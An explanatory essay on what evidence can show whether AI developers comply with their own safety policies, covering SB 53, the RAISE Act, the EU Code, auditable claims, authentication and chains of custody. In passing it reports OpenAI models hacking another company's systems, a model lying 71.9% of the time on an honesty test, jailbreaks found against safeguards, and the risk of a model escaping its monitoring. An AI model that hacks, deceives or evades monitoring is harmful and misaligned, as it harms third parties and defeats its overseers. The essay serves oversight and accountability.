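# What should count as evidence that an AI developer follows its safety policy

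## Safety policies and why following them is hard to check

A safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. Companies and laws often call it a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea, and the first policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to adopt one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

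AI developers' safety policies began as voluntary promises. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow theirs, and other governments have adopted similar rules. Whether a company did what its policy says therefore now matters legally, and someone has to be able to prove whether it did. That proof depends on artifacts, which are documents, logs, files, certificates or recorded acts that someone offers as evidence. The companies hold most of these artifacts.

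### What a policy contains

The policies differ, but most share the same parts. A capability threshold describes something a model might become able to do that would call for stronger protection. Evaluations test how close a model is to the threshold. Safeguards include limits on what users can get out of the model and security around its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). Decision rights determine who reviews the test results and who may approve a release or must stop one. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven included a commitment to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. All twelve had some provision on accountability.

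OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, says the company does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the risks they pose "are sufficiently minimized." In biology and chemistry, "High" means roughly that the model could give a novice meaningful help toward creating a known threat. To keep this promise for a single model, staff have to test it well enough that a capable model does not look weak, compare the results with the threshold, build safeguards, and judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Someone then has to hold the release until that judgment is made. An outsider checking whether OpenAI kept the promise has to learn about every one of these steps, but only the release happens in public.

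### The duties that make policies binding

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its stricter requirements apply to a "large frontier developer," meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a policy that covers ten topics, from thresholds to internal governance.

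With each new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under the policy. A system card, the report on tests and safeguards that developers already publish with a model, can meet this requirement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot get these summaries through a records request.

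Under SB 53, a large developer commits one violation if it breaks its safety policy and a separate one if it makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows that policy. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, but the duty to follow the policy has no such exception. A company that missed a required test but honestly and reasonably believed it had run them all could therefore avoid liability for saying so and still owe a penalty for the missed test. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue.

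The act requires developers to keep records in only one case. If a developer blacks out part of a document it has to publish, it must keep the full text for five years. The act does not require it to keep raw test results, the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, or the email in which somebody objected. Incident reports supply little of this missing evidence, because most of the conditions that trigger a report require that someone has already been seriously harmed. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026.

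New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, often word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same five-year rule for redacted material, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, and the penalty can reach $3 million for a repeat violation. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that names someone to answer official inquiries. Registration is open, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general announced on November 17 a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services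 can write rules under the act, but it is unclear whether it will use that power to demand better records.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI spells out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. The Code goes further than the American acts in creating records that someone other than the developer holds. Signatories are to have independent external evaluators test each new model unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, and the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days of access. After a serious incident, a signatory has to give the European AI Office an analysis of the root cause and the chain of events.

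| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
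| Retention of records | Full text of redacted publications, five years | Full text of redacted publications, five years | Incident documentation, at least five years |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a financial services office | European Commission |

Illinois has since mandated yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, which California and New York did not. Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reported this requirement of SB 315 while the bill awaited signature. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

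### Who can tell

Suppose a team tests whether a new model can help someone make biological weapons. The score is close to the threshold, and a committee decides that the model falls below it. The company's servers hold the scores, the test runs that the team discarded, the messages in which someone disagreed, and any notes the committee took. The public gets a few paragraphs in a system card that the company wrote. A few other people may know more, such as an outside evaluator under contract or an employee willing to talk (SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation), but nearly everyone else has to rely on the company's account.

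Outsiders can check some things unaided, chiefly whether a document exists. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised. Anyone could look on OpenAI's website to see what it had published. It is harder for outsiders to check what a developer has done. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), which sets out the Midas Project's findings, describes a case involving Google. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's policy commits it to fresh evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance." A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's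 evaluations applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. That may be true, but although the scores and the policy were public, the evaluations were not, so outsiders had no way to learn when they took place or what they covered.

The people who know whether a developer is following its policy are also under pressure. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that its strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a finding of "below the threshold" is worth a great deal of money to the company that makes it, which is reason enough to want evidence beyond the finding itself.

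How far SB 53 closes this gap is disputed. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, complains that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about the lack of systematic verification. Developers must submit summaries and incident reports, and the attorney general can sue, but the act gives no official a right to inspect a developer's files and requires no audit. Ziosi also thinks California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Even subpoenas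 may not get an attorney general far if the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI are true. It accuses the company of handing over little beyond public material and redacted messages.

### Compliance and adequacy

Compliance means doing what the policy says. It is separate from adequacy, which is whether the policy is good enough, because a developer can follow a weak policy exactly or break a strong one. People who argue about AI companies often confuse the two.

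Anthropic's two documents show why it is useful to distinguish legal commitments from voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law, separate from its longer, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher finds the legal document much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them, and expects that an auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic had followed it, because it is easy to follow. Gallagher writes as a critic, but any developer has a reason to write down less if the law binds it to whatever it writes down. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that a law without detailed standards is arguably better while the technology changes this fast. Proof that a company complied would not settle whether he is right.

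The two questions do overlap where a policy uses words like "sufficiently minimized." Judging whether OpenAI complied with that clause seems to require a view on how much risk is acceptable, which is a question about adequacy. A partial solution is to ask a narrower question that can be answered from records, which is whether the people the policy puts in charge made the judgment before the release, with real test results available to them.

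### Admissibility, weight and proof

Lawyers distinguish between the admissibility of evidence, which is whether a court may consider it at all, and its weight, which is how much it should persuade whoever considers it. For example, a judge may admit a company's flattering memo about itself, and the jury may give it almost no weight. A frank letter from the company to its lawyer may be highly persuasive, but the judge will usually exclude it. Journalists and insurers have no rules of admissibility to apply, so only weight matters to them. However, when a court excludes evidence because it is unreliable, they have reason to discount it too.

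Whether a developer is found to have broken its safety policy depends partly on who bears the burden of proof and how convincing the evidence has to be. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove the breach. The act names no standard of proof for this, so presumably the ordinary civil standard applies, and the breach has to be shown to be more likely than not. The act's rule on retaliation against employees shifts the burden to the company once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way regardless. Europe puts the burden on a developer that declines to sign the Code, which has to demonstrate by other means that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Missing records can therefore protect a developer when the state has to prove a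 breach, but they hurt it when it has to prove compliance.

The weight of an artifact can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the artifact if the developer complied divided by its probability if the developer did not. A test log with a ratio of 3 is three times as probable from a company that followed its policy as from one that didn't. A press statement about how seriously the company takes safety is about as probable either way, so it should not change anyone's view of whether the company complied. No one can measure these probabilities precisely for AI developers, because there are hardly any settled cases to count. The ratio is still useful because it requires people to consider how easily a careless company could have produced a well-made test report, which they forget to do when they ask whether a careful company would have produced it.

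Courts have long had to judge records written by the side with the most to lose, such as a bank's records in a dispute over a balance or a hospital's after a botched operation. Judges could not throw out all of these records, since often there was no other evidence, and they could not simply believe them either. So they learned to ask who made an entry and how that person knew, whether the entry was routine or written with a lawsuit in mind, and who could have changed it since. The same questions apply to an evaluation log or the minutes of a release meeting. But a court can also order a company to produce the rest of the file and make the author answer for it under oath. Someone reading a system card can do neither, and should give it less weight than a court could after hearing its author cross-examined.

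## Turning a commitment into a claim that can be checked

To weigh a system card, a test log or a set of minutes as evidence, a reader first has to know which claim it is meant to prove. "OpenAI followed its safety policy" is too vague to test, because the policy has had more than one version, it applies to many models, and people disagree about what some of its clauses require. Two people can read the same test report and reach opposite conclusions only because they have different claims in mind.

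### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what a claim needs before anyone can check it. The paper is about AI agents (programs that take actions such as sending email), but its definition works for companies too. A claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
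- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" is too vague to check against a log. Zhao's main example is a firm that states that "a person approves every external email." The auditable version is that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person had already approved a permission that covered it and named the recipient and the file. This is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. Making a claim checkable usually narrows it, so it is worth checking what was left out.

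Zhao adapts the definition from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts. Under that standard, practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence before they accept a job. The decision rule also has to be set before the company looks at its records, because otherwise the company can usually find a rule that it passes.

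There are three possible verdicts. A claim is **contradicted** when the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy, and the record of that action has been shown to be genuine. It is **supported** when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and every one of them conformed. Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the missing record. To establish that a required step, such as an approval, never happened, the auditor needs complete records of such steps for the period, because otherwise the approval may have been given and its record lost. Zhao would have auditors report a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict.

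### Why one exception is enough

It is much easier to contradict a claim than to support it. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories of an agent that is claimed to have sent no email without permission. In the first, the agent sends two emails with valid permissions and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable." Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have been different if the agent had sent the third email, such as a record kept by a mail gateway that the agent does not control.

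Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If genuine records show that one email was sent in March, and a complete list of permissions contains none that covers it, the claim is false even if every other email that month had a valid permission.

The proof assumes that the party under audit may leave actions out of its records but never invents them, and that independent writers are accurate. Zhao allows a different team at the same firm to count as independent. That is a generous assumption for an AI developer just before a major release, when every team may want the model to ship.

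### An example: clause 4

An invented example helps show what each kind of evidence can prove. Clause 4, version 3, of a developer's safety policy reads: "We do not release a model rated High for cyber capability until the listed safeguards have passed their tests and the safety committee has approved the release." The developer rated its model M High, released it, and claims that M met clause 4. Four records are relevant to that claim.

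| Record | Who writes it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation log | The testing software, which the evaluation team runs | M's scores, and when the tests behind the High rating took place |
| Safeguard tests | The safeguards team | Whether each listed safeguard passed, when, and on which version of M |
| Committee minutes | The committee's secretary | Whether and when the committee approved the release, and which reports it had |
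| Deployment record | The system that puts models into service | When people outside the company could first use M |

Under this wording, genuine records contradict the claim if they show that M became available before the committee had approved it or before every listed safeguard had passed. They support the claim if they cover every listed safeguard and every route by which outsiders could use M, and show that the approval and all the passes came before the first use. If missing records prevent either finding, the claim is undecidable.

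Suppose the list has three safeguards. The committee approved M on June 9 and the company released it on June 10. The reports on two safeguards are from early June, but the report on the third, a misuse monitor, is dated June 12. That date suggests a breach but doesn't prove one, because the clause requires the test to come before the release, and someone may have written up the result late. The claim is contradicted if the testing system's record shows that the monitor first passed on June 11, and undecidable if nobody can find out when the test ran.

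In clause 4, "release" means the first use by anyone outside the company, including in a preview. OpenAI put out a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the full model in July, so a rule that counted only the full release would have allowed a month of outside use without approval. The clause applies only once the company has "rated" a model High, so a company can delay the duty by delaying the rating. If the evaluation log shows that the scores warranted a High rating the company hadn't given, that would point to a flaw in clause 4 or a breach of another clause, but not a breach of clause 4 as worded.

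The records also have to be about the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of that model's safeguards, a system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. They tested it on earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking in December 2025 to GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026. OpenAI disclosed this and thought the newer model would probably not change the results much. That may be right, but these tests would not count if clause 4 required tests on M itself.

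### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risk at each level and lists the safeguards it calls for. At High for cybersecurity, these include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment." Misalignment means that a model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put these protections in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

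OpenAI replied that the clause did not apply. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous." It said it had meant that a model needs these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

Those words appear in the framework, but in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a capable and autonomous model might escape its monitoring. The safeguards column has no such condition. In OpenAI's favor, the safeguards are presumably meant to address the risks listed beside them, and a second table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy. But that second table calls for the report whenever a model has High capability in any tracked category, with no separate test of autonomy. The framework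 also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to make this argument inside a safeguards report, and that a lack of autonomy did not excuse it from writing one. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems better, although the text does not rule out OpenAI's.

At least one outsider had read the clause the same way before any dispute over it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the then-new version, lists misalignment safeguards, qualified with "probably," among the things that High cyber capability triggers.

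A reviewer can check the claim under each reading without first choosing between them. On the Midas Project's reading, the claim is that OpenAI had sufficient misalignment safeguards before it used the model internally on a large scale. The system card comes close to contradicting this. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks." The framework does not define "large-scale," so whether the internal use qualified remains open.

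On OpenAI's reading, whether the clause applied depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy," and US government testers saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test, which required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Without a threshold, nobody can say how much autonomy would have triggered the clause, even with more logs.

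One could still check the narrower claim that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework, decided before the release that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the group had confirmed this. The framework commits the company to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a dated record. That record would show whether OpenAI reached its view before the release or only after the criticism began, though it would not prove that the group was right.

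### Who decides what a clause means

Gallagher points out that no independent body could have settled the question before the model shipped. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That is a different question from what the framework requires of a model it does cover. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

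If the attorney general sued, a court would have to interpret the clause. Judges often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which would help the Midas Project's case. They are also reluctant to penalize someone under a rule whose meaning was not clear in advance. That would help OpenAI, though the reluctance makes less sense when the accused wrote the rule and could have fixed it at any time. The outcome is still hard to predict. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a developer breaking its own policy under SB 53 "remains legally unclear".

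If it matters what OpenAI originally meant, evidence can help show it. Drafts from early 2025 that contained the autonomy condition would be persuasive, because nobody then had a reason to invent it for this model. A note published alongside the model is much weaker evidence, because a company that had just noticed a missed requirement might well write the same note. Neither the drafts nor the note would settle whether the public was entitled to rely on the published wording.

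The uncertainty continued after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its safety policy under SB 53. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It describes risk tiers numbered one to three. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not assigned the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra a tier in any category. Forlini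 also found no tiers in the models' system cards.

OpenAI promised less in the framework than this accusation implies. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable." It defines no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for risks from AI that improves itself. No sentence plainly commits OpenAI to publishing a model's tier. But other passages are firmer. OpenAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that before release it runs tests meant to indicate whether a model has reached a new tier.

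OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer framework explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) had similarly announced that the newer framework "applies relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework.

This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber use almost the same words as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical, and readers can work out that this corresponds to Tier 3 by comparing the tiers with the framework. The answer is also reasonable for biological and chemical weapons, where the tiers match the older levels too.

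The answer is weaker for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, although its rules on AI self-improvement cover part of the same ground, so a reader cannot translate one scale into the other. OpenAI also wrote, without any qualifier, that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control harms would be. Two claims follow from that sentence, and they need different evidence:

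- **OpenAI made such an estimate for GPT-5.6.** This is undecidable from outside. The estimate, if it exists, is in the company's files.
- **OpenAI published a summary of it.** Anyone can look for the summary that SB 53 requires with each new model. The search has to go beyond system cards, because the framework also provides for a separate model report.

If OpenAI made an estimate without publishing anything about it, it kept its promise to assess the risk but may have broken the law's requirement to report it. The accusation that OpenAI "assigned no tiers" doesn't distinguish the promise from the legal requirement. It also focuses on the weakest point, because OpenAI can readily defend the lack of tiers by citing the words "where appropriate and practicable".

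### When the policy changes

The four-part definition includes the policy's version because companies change their policies, sometimes while the conduct in question is still going on. The sensible rule is to judge an action by the version in force when it happened. Later changes neither excuse an earlier breach nor turn compliant conduct into one.

Gallagher reports that Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause development from its voluntary policy in February 2026. The change does not affect whether earlier releases complied, but after it the policy had no pause commitment to break. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. In July, while the policy was still a draft, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds according to Stelling and colleagues. Whether that release was a breach depends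 on whether a draft is binding, which a test report cannot establish.

The case of OpenAI's Astra model shows how precise the dates may have to be. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that is Critical for cybersecurity until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 18, 2026, the company announced it was rewriting the framework after finding that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of one kind of training. To check whether OpenAI complied, an auditor would need to know when it concluded that Astra was Critical, when it specified the safeguards, and what training took place in between. The auditor would also have to decide whether finding that Astra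 might be Critical was enough to trigger the clause. The pause in some training is evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that OpenAI halted development, as the clause requires.

Outsiders may not know which version of a policy is current. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI publishes important changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of making them. So for up to a month, someone could be checking a new model against a version the company has already replaced. Companies could easily fix this by publishing each version, with its effective date, before it takes effect.

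### Words that no record can settle

Some commitments can't be checked from records alone, even complete ones. Zhao gives the example of a rule that an agent "discloses no identifying information." A complete log would contain every word the agent sent, but someone would still have to judge which words identify a person. Safety policies contain many terms that require similar judgment, including "adequate," "appropriate" and "acceptable."

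An expert could accept all the test results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex and still reasonably disagree with its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In one set of tests, attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer a whole range of forbidden requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute developed one of its own in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient partly because it expected its monitoring to catch people who got past them.

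A developer can make such clauses easier to check by naming who must make the judgment and which results they must have, and by setting pass marks in advance. The Preparedness Framework already has OpenAI identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so an auditor could check whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results. Minutes and pass marks cannot show that the committee understood the reports, or that the marks were high enough.

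A numerical threshold doesn't make a commitment checkable if it is unclear what the threshold applies to. xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released one that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. The policy could have prevented this dispute by specifying which models the threshold covered.

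Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If they are right, an outsider can use the framework mainly to check whether OpenAI followed its own procedure. According to Ziosi, one choice California still faces in carrying out SB 53 is how detailed policies should be. More detail would make breaches easier to prove, but without a legal minimum it would also give companies another reason to promise little.

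### What ratings of policies can show

Several groups grade the policies themselves, but a good grade does not show that a company behaves well. Stelling and colleagues, working with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider." Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

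These scores are evidence about how adequate a policy is and how easy it would be to check, but not about whether the company follows it. The researchers looked only at the documents, and they warn that their method may overrate a company that makes detailed commitments and then ignores them, and underrate one that does careful work but writes little down. Companies with high scores may even have more breaches, because they have made more commitments that they could break. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results, but publishing one would not have changed its policy's score.

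## Authentication and chain of custody

Suppose the developer in the clause 4 example produces minutes showing that its safety committee approved model M on June 9, the day before the release. The minutes help the developer only if they are a real record of that meeting and were not fabricated later. In law, authentication means showing that an item is what the person offering it says it is.

### The low bar of Rule 901

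In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what they claim. The judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that the item is probably genuine, even if the judge doubts it. If so, the jury sees the item and decides for itself. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, traces this standard to a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Huddleston v. United States*. California's attorney general would normally sue under SB 53 in a state court, where the Evidence Code sets nearly the same test.

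The easiest way to authenticate an item is to have a witness who knows it testify. The committee's secretary, for example, can usually authenticate the minutes by testifying to having typed them on June 9. The witness doesn't need to have made the item. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), one side claimed that a recorded phone call was a deepfake, but a federal court in Virginia accepted it because a witness knew the speaker's voice. In a memo discussing the case for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), its reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, considers the standard too low for such cases because a good fake would fool the same witness.

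A party can also rely on an item's distinctive characteristics, which are details that, together with the circumstances, point to its source. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case in which police never found the device that recorded a video of an assault. The victim recognized the bedroom, the clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the Iowa Supreme Court held that this was enough to authenticate the video. A court might likewise admit a leaked message from inside an AI company if the message uses project names that only staff knew and replies to another message that the company admits is real.

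Authentication also depends on who offers the document. When a company hands over a file in response to a legal demand, courts usually treat that as good evidence that the file is genuine if the other side uses it against the company. The attorney general could therefore authenticate the developer's evaluation log easily, but the developer would need a witness or a certificate to use the same log in its defense.

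### Certificates and hashes

Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a party replace the witness with a written certificate from a qualified person, as long as the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the evaluation log. The person certifies that the system produces accurate results. (Rule 901(b)(9) allows similar proof through testimony, and the committee has drafted a Rule 707 with a stricter test for some AI output.)

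Rule 902(14) covers copies of data. A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, in practice nearly always a comparison of hashes, shows the copy to be true. A hash function computes a short string from the whole contents of a file. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-page memo or a terabyte of model weights. An examiner computes the hashes of the original and the copy. If the hashes differ, the files differ, perhaps by a single character. If they match, the files are almost certainly identical, because the chance that two given files would match by accident is about 1 in 2^256, or 1 in 10^77.

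Matching hashes prove only that two files are the same. Suppose someone deletes ten lines from the evaluation log on June 15 and an examiner copies it on June 20. The hashes of the log and the copy will match, because the examiner copied the edited log. To show that the log hasn't changed since June 9, the developer needs a hash that someone recorded on June 9 and that nobody could replace afterward.

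### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is the documented sequence of who held an item and what they did to it. In the standard example, an officer seizes a bag of white powder from a defendant's car, seals and labels it, and signs it into a storeroom. A technician signs it out, tests it and returns it. Bags of powder look much alike, so without those signatures nobody could be sure that the technician tested the powder that the officer seized.

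Chains of custody often have gaps, such as a missing signature or a weekend that nobody can account for. The US Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that gaps normally affect the weight of the evidence and not its admissibility. This follows from the low bar of Rule 901(a). A jury can reasonably find that the powder in court is the powder that was seized even if one signature is missing, so the judge admits it and the defense argues about the gap. A judge may exclude the item if the gap is so large, or the signs of tampering so strong, that no reasonable jury could find it was the same item.

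Courts are less strict about the chain of custody for items that people can tell apart, such as a gun with a serial number. Files are even harder to tell apart than powder, since anyone can copy or edit one without leaving a mark. A hash works like a serial number computed from the file's contents. If the testers recorded the hash of M's weights in May, and the file in court has the same hash, it hardly matters who held the file in between. Without an early hash, the developer has to account for everyone who could have changed the file.

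Digital custody evidence often consists of statements by the people who run the systems. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), which Capra also describes, a man suing a casino claimed that someone had inserted fake speech into footage from police and casino cameras, citing a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. A police systems administrator declared that the department had no ability to add audio or video, and a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's files. The judge watched the footage and rejected the claim. An AI developer would probably offer similar declarations about its evaluation log. They deserve some weight, but anyone relying on them should find out who has permission to edit the log, especially if the administrator works for the team whose results are in dispute.

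### From the weights file to the release

For a safety policy, authentication has to establish whether the model the company released is the one it tested, a question courts rarely face. Outsiders usually know a model only by its name, and the company can give that name to a different file at any time.

Zhao lists "The deployed agent is the one we documented" as one of six common claims about AI agents. To check it, an auditor compares the identifiers in the record of a run with those of the versions in force, for the model, the descriptions of the tools it can use, and controls such as an approval gate. Documenting the model alone is not enough, but Zhao points out that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only the documentation of datasets and models, with whole systems left to future work.

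Clause 4 requires the same comparison. Between the end of M's training and its release, the model and the report about it pass through seven handovers, and at each one someone could substitute something, deliberately or by mistake. The training team saves M's weights as a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model at one point in its training. The testers add the safeguards and a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation). They run the tests with a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and scores the answers.

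| Handover | What someone could substitute | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The training team gives the testers M's weights | An earlier or less capable checkpoint | Hash computed by the training system on saving, compared with the hash computed by the harness on loading |
| The testers add the system prompt and safeguards | A stricter prompt or filter than users will get | Version and hash of each settings file, logged with every run |
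| The harness runs the tests | Fewer attempts, less computing time or easier tasks | Harness version and settings in the evaluation log |
| The harness delivers the results | A selection of favorable runs | The computing cluster's own list of jobs, including abandoned ones |
| The evaluation team writes the report | Altered figures, or figures from another model | The raw results and the report's edit history |
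| The committee receives the report | A draft that leaves out a bad result | The report's hash or version number in the minutes |
| The company releases M | Different weights, prompt or safeguards | Hashes computed by the serving system, which runs M for users, as it loads each file |

The last comparison works only if the serving system computes its own hashes. In Zhao's email example, the mail gateway hashes each attachment itself, so its record can differ from the agent's. If M's serving system copied the hash from the evaluation report, the two would match even if the company had released a different model.

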